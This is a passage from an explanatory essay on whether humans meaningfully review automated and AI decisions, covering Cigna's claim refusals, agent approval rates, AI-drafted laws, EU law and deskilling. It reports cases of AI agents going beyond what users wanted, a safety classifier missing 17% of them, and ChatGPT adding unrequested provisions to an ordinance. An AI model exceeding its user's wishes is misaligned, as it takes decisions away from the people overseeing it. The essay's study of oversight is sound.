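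The software, called PxDx, checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was on Cigna's list for that test or treatment. If the diagnosis was not listed, the claim went to a doctor, who could sign refusals in batches without opening any patient's file. Cigna replied that the process was simple sorting technology with no algorithms or AI. It said PxDx covered about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked, and that a doctor whose claim was refused could resubmit it with a corrected code.

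Cigna's defence is partly reasonable, because comparing two codes doesn't require a doctor. But many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and 1.2 seconds is too short for that. The company also expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals would have revealed few of the mistakes. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed against the refusal of a $350 blood test and won after seven months, when an outside reviewer found the test had been necessary.

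Cigna had previously paid many of these claims without any review, so its doctors did not exactly lose power over them. The company estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 more refusals and save $2.4 million a year. The doctors' signatures let Cigna refuse claims that had been too small to be worth a doctor's time to review. Patients therefore lost money to Cigna or, by its own account, to the employers whose health plans it runs.

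Managers can also make a proper review impossible by setting time targets. According to an article on the website of PNHP, an American doctors' organisation, Cigna's performance dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Some of its doctors complained that they could not do the job well in that time. A drop in the time allowed can therefore show, before any errors come to light, that reviews are about to get worse.

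### Approving what AI agents do

An AI agent can ask for approval dozens of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks before it changes a file or runs a command. Anthropic said in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests. In an analysis published that February, it found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

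The experienced users may still have been paying attention. They interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so many of them seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This may well be a better way to supervise, because a person who has to approve fifty harmless requests will probably approve the next one too, whether or not it is harmless.

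| Who approves | What prepares the decision | Kind of software | Changed or rejected | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish clerks | Points for fixed answers | Simple algorithm | Reportedly 0.58% | Unknown |
| Spanish police | Weighted questionnaire | Simple statistical model | About 5% | Unknown |
| Cigna's doctors | Matching of codes | Simple algorithm | Unknown | 1.2 seconds |
| Claude Code users | AI agent | Modern AI | About 7% | Unknown |

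Users of modern AI look the most independent on these figures, but the comparison means very little. Approving an agent's request to rename a file is nothing like making a decision about police protection. There also seem to be no public results for any of the four groups from tests that plant errors to see whether people catch them.

Anthropic has since offered users a mode in which a second AI system approves routine actions and blocks risky ones. The company tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the system missed 17% of them. That error rate is worrying for unsupervised work, but nobody knows whether users who approve 93% of requests would have caught more.

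Better AI may also make people less careful. In an experiment by the management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 recruiters assessed job applications with help from AI systems of different quality. Those with the better system paid less attention and assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse one. Wolfe's volunteers similarly missed more tools when tools were rare. If the pattern holds elsewhere, planted errors will become more necessary as AI systems improve.

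The coin-flip experiment with data specialists was close to a planted-error test, except that every option was defensible. If the agent sometimes argued for a clearly wrong option, the experiment would show how much protection the specialists provide.

### Laws that AI has drafted

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked it for a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters, and told his 35 colleagues only after the ordinance had passed. ChatGPT had added provisions he had not requested, including a thirty-day deadline for the replacement. The councillors could read the text and could have rejected it, so they kept their formal authority and probably their effective authority. But no one outside Rosário's office could have told which ideas were his and which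 came from ChatGPT.

Governments have since made larger plans. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to help write and amend its laws, and said this could make lawmaking 70% faster. The country has no elected parliament that can block a law, so its laws already received little legislative review. In January 2026 journalists reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations, producing a first draft in about 20 minutes. The department's top lawyer reportedly told staff that a rule didn't need to be perfect or even very good, only good enough.

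Legislators have rarely written their own laws, however. A 2019 investigation by American newspapers found that state legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills in eight years copied almost entirely from texts by companies and campaign groups. More than 2,100 of them became law. A legislator who instructs an AI system to draft a bill, instead of using a lobbyist's draft, could gain influence.

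Whether officials who approve an AI system's draft still make the decision depends largely on who writes the instructions and who checks the result. Drafting is a form of agenda control, so to let others check for rubber-stamping, a government would have to keep the instructions, the first draft and the options the system left out. Researchers could then measure how much officials changed before publication and how much a public consultation changed afterwards. They could also ask officials to explain particular clauses, since an official who can't say why a deadline is thirty days probably didn't choose it.

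### Who decides in the eyes of the law?

European Union law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. Data protection authorities had already said that human involvement must be more than token, and in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

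A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor credit score. SCHUFA told her roughly how it calculated scores but kept the details secret. It argued that it made no decision and only supplied information to the bank. The bank could say that its decision was not purely automated. If both arguments had succeeded, the woman could not have used the rule on automated decisions against either SCHUFA or the bank. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

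The court therefore looked for effective authority behind the formal decision, much as a historian asks who really governed under the last Merovingian kings. The court did not define "strongly". An override rate could help a claimant show that a lender always follows the score, but the lender could reply that the score is usually right. A planted-error test would be better evidence for both sides.

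An American judge reached a similar result in a lawsuit by Cigna's customers, whose insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was necessary. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge rejected Cigna's view that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also accepted that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a case can't oversee anything. But the case was at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. He also found that Cigna's PxDx system had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. Cigna (2025) has since denied, in its answer to the lawsuit, that PxDx is an "algorithm".

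Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too much. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

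These duties were to apply to uses such as police risk scores from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring high-risk systems they already used into compliance. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes VioGén as likely to be high-risk, so the women VioGén assesses may have to wait several years for this protection.

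Article 14 also has a gap that the SCHUFA judgment does not, because the AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. That exclusion would probably cover the Polish scoring system and a European version of PxDx, yet a clerk can rubber-stamp the output of a simple points table as easily as that of a language model. The rule on automated decisions applies to both kinds of system, but only where nobody is meaningfully involved. Article 14 requires that people be able to reverse a decision but sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch, so an organisation could comply on paper with a well-designed override button that nobody uses.

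### Does AI destroy institutions?

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, argue that a better approval interface won't solve the problem. They call current AI systems a death sentence for civic institutions such as courts, universities and the press. They think this follows from what the systems are designed to do, even if everyone uses them with good intentions.

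Hartzog and Silbey argue, in part, that an institution suffers whether its AI system is right or wrong. In their account, people learn to judge difficult cases by deciding them and by taking over from experienced colleagues. When an AI system is good enough to replace that work, staff lose practice and newcomers never get any. When the system makes errors, fewer people know how to find and repair them.

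Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI "short-circuits" decisions by removing the points where someone might stop, object or reconsider. The rules end up inside the software, where the people applying them can no longer see or question them. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a computer warning of American missiles was false and did not pass it on. Petrov's case shows the limits of an override rate, since one override in a career may matter more than thousands of routine ones.

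A third concern, that AI isolates people from their colleagues, has less to do with review. Some of the paper's claims about AI's limits, such as that it can't produce original ideas, already look dated, but the argument about institutions doesn't depend on them.

Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces the abstract of a response to Hartzog and Silbey by Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School. He says they seem to compare AI with institutions as they ought to work. But real courts and universities are often slow, expensive and unfair, and someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. Perlman doesn't deny the risks, but he wants to weigh them separately for each use.

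The law professor Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, thinks the question of comparison partly misses the point, because Hartzog and Silbey care about an institution's results and also about the habits and relationships that make people trust it. He also notes that people were losing respect for institutional roles long before AI, and compares AI to an accelerant on a house already burning. Perlman disclosed that Claude had helped draft his response, though he had thought of nearly all the points himself.

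Studies of skill loss give Hartzog and Silbey some support. A 2025 study examined 19 doctors in Poland who had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies and had begun using AI to spot growths. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived and in 22.4% a few months after. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. But a fall of a fifth within months among doctors this experienced is a serious warning.

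An experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students suggests that the design of an AI tool matters too. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some students an ordinary AI chatbot for practising mathematics. These students did much better in practice, but on an exam without AI they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. Other students practised with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and their exam results were about the same as those of students without AI. This counts against the idea that AI inevitably erodes expertise. Hartzog and Silbey seem to accept that some AI tools may be less harmful. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discuss the case for AI tools built for a particular institution, which would make little sense if every kind of AI were fatal to institutions.

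Perlman's question is also worth asking about decisions people make with AI. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining the two tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better than the person, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong times. A reviewer who changes more decisions could therefore be worse for a patient or a benefit claimant than one who changes fewer.

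Hartzog and Silbey could be right about the staff while Perlman is right about the public. Imagine an office whose AI system improves over ten years while its reviewers get out of practice:

| | Errors per 1,000 cases | Share that reviewers catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Ten years later | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| If an update then makes the system as bad as it was at first | 100 | 40% | 60 |

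After ten years, the public gets better decisions than before, and the override rate has fallen from 8% to 0.8%. The low rate is a sign of a good system, and nobody has reason to complain. But the reviewers have lost half their ability to catch errors, so a fault that once let 20 mistakes through would now let through 60. The office could discover this before a bad update only by regularly planting errors, or by having staff decide some cases without the AI system and checking the results. It would also need separate results for newer staff, who may never have decided a case alone.
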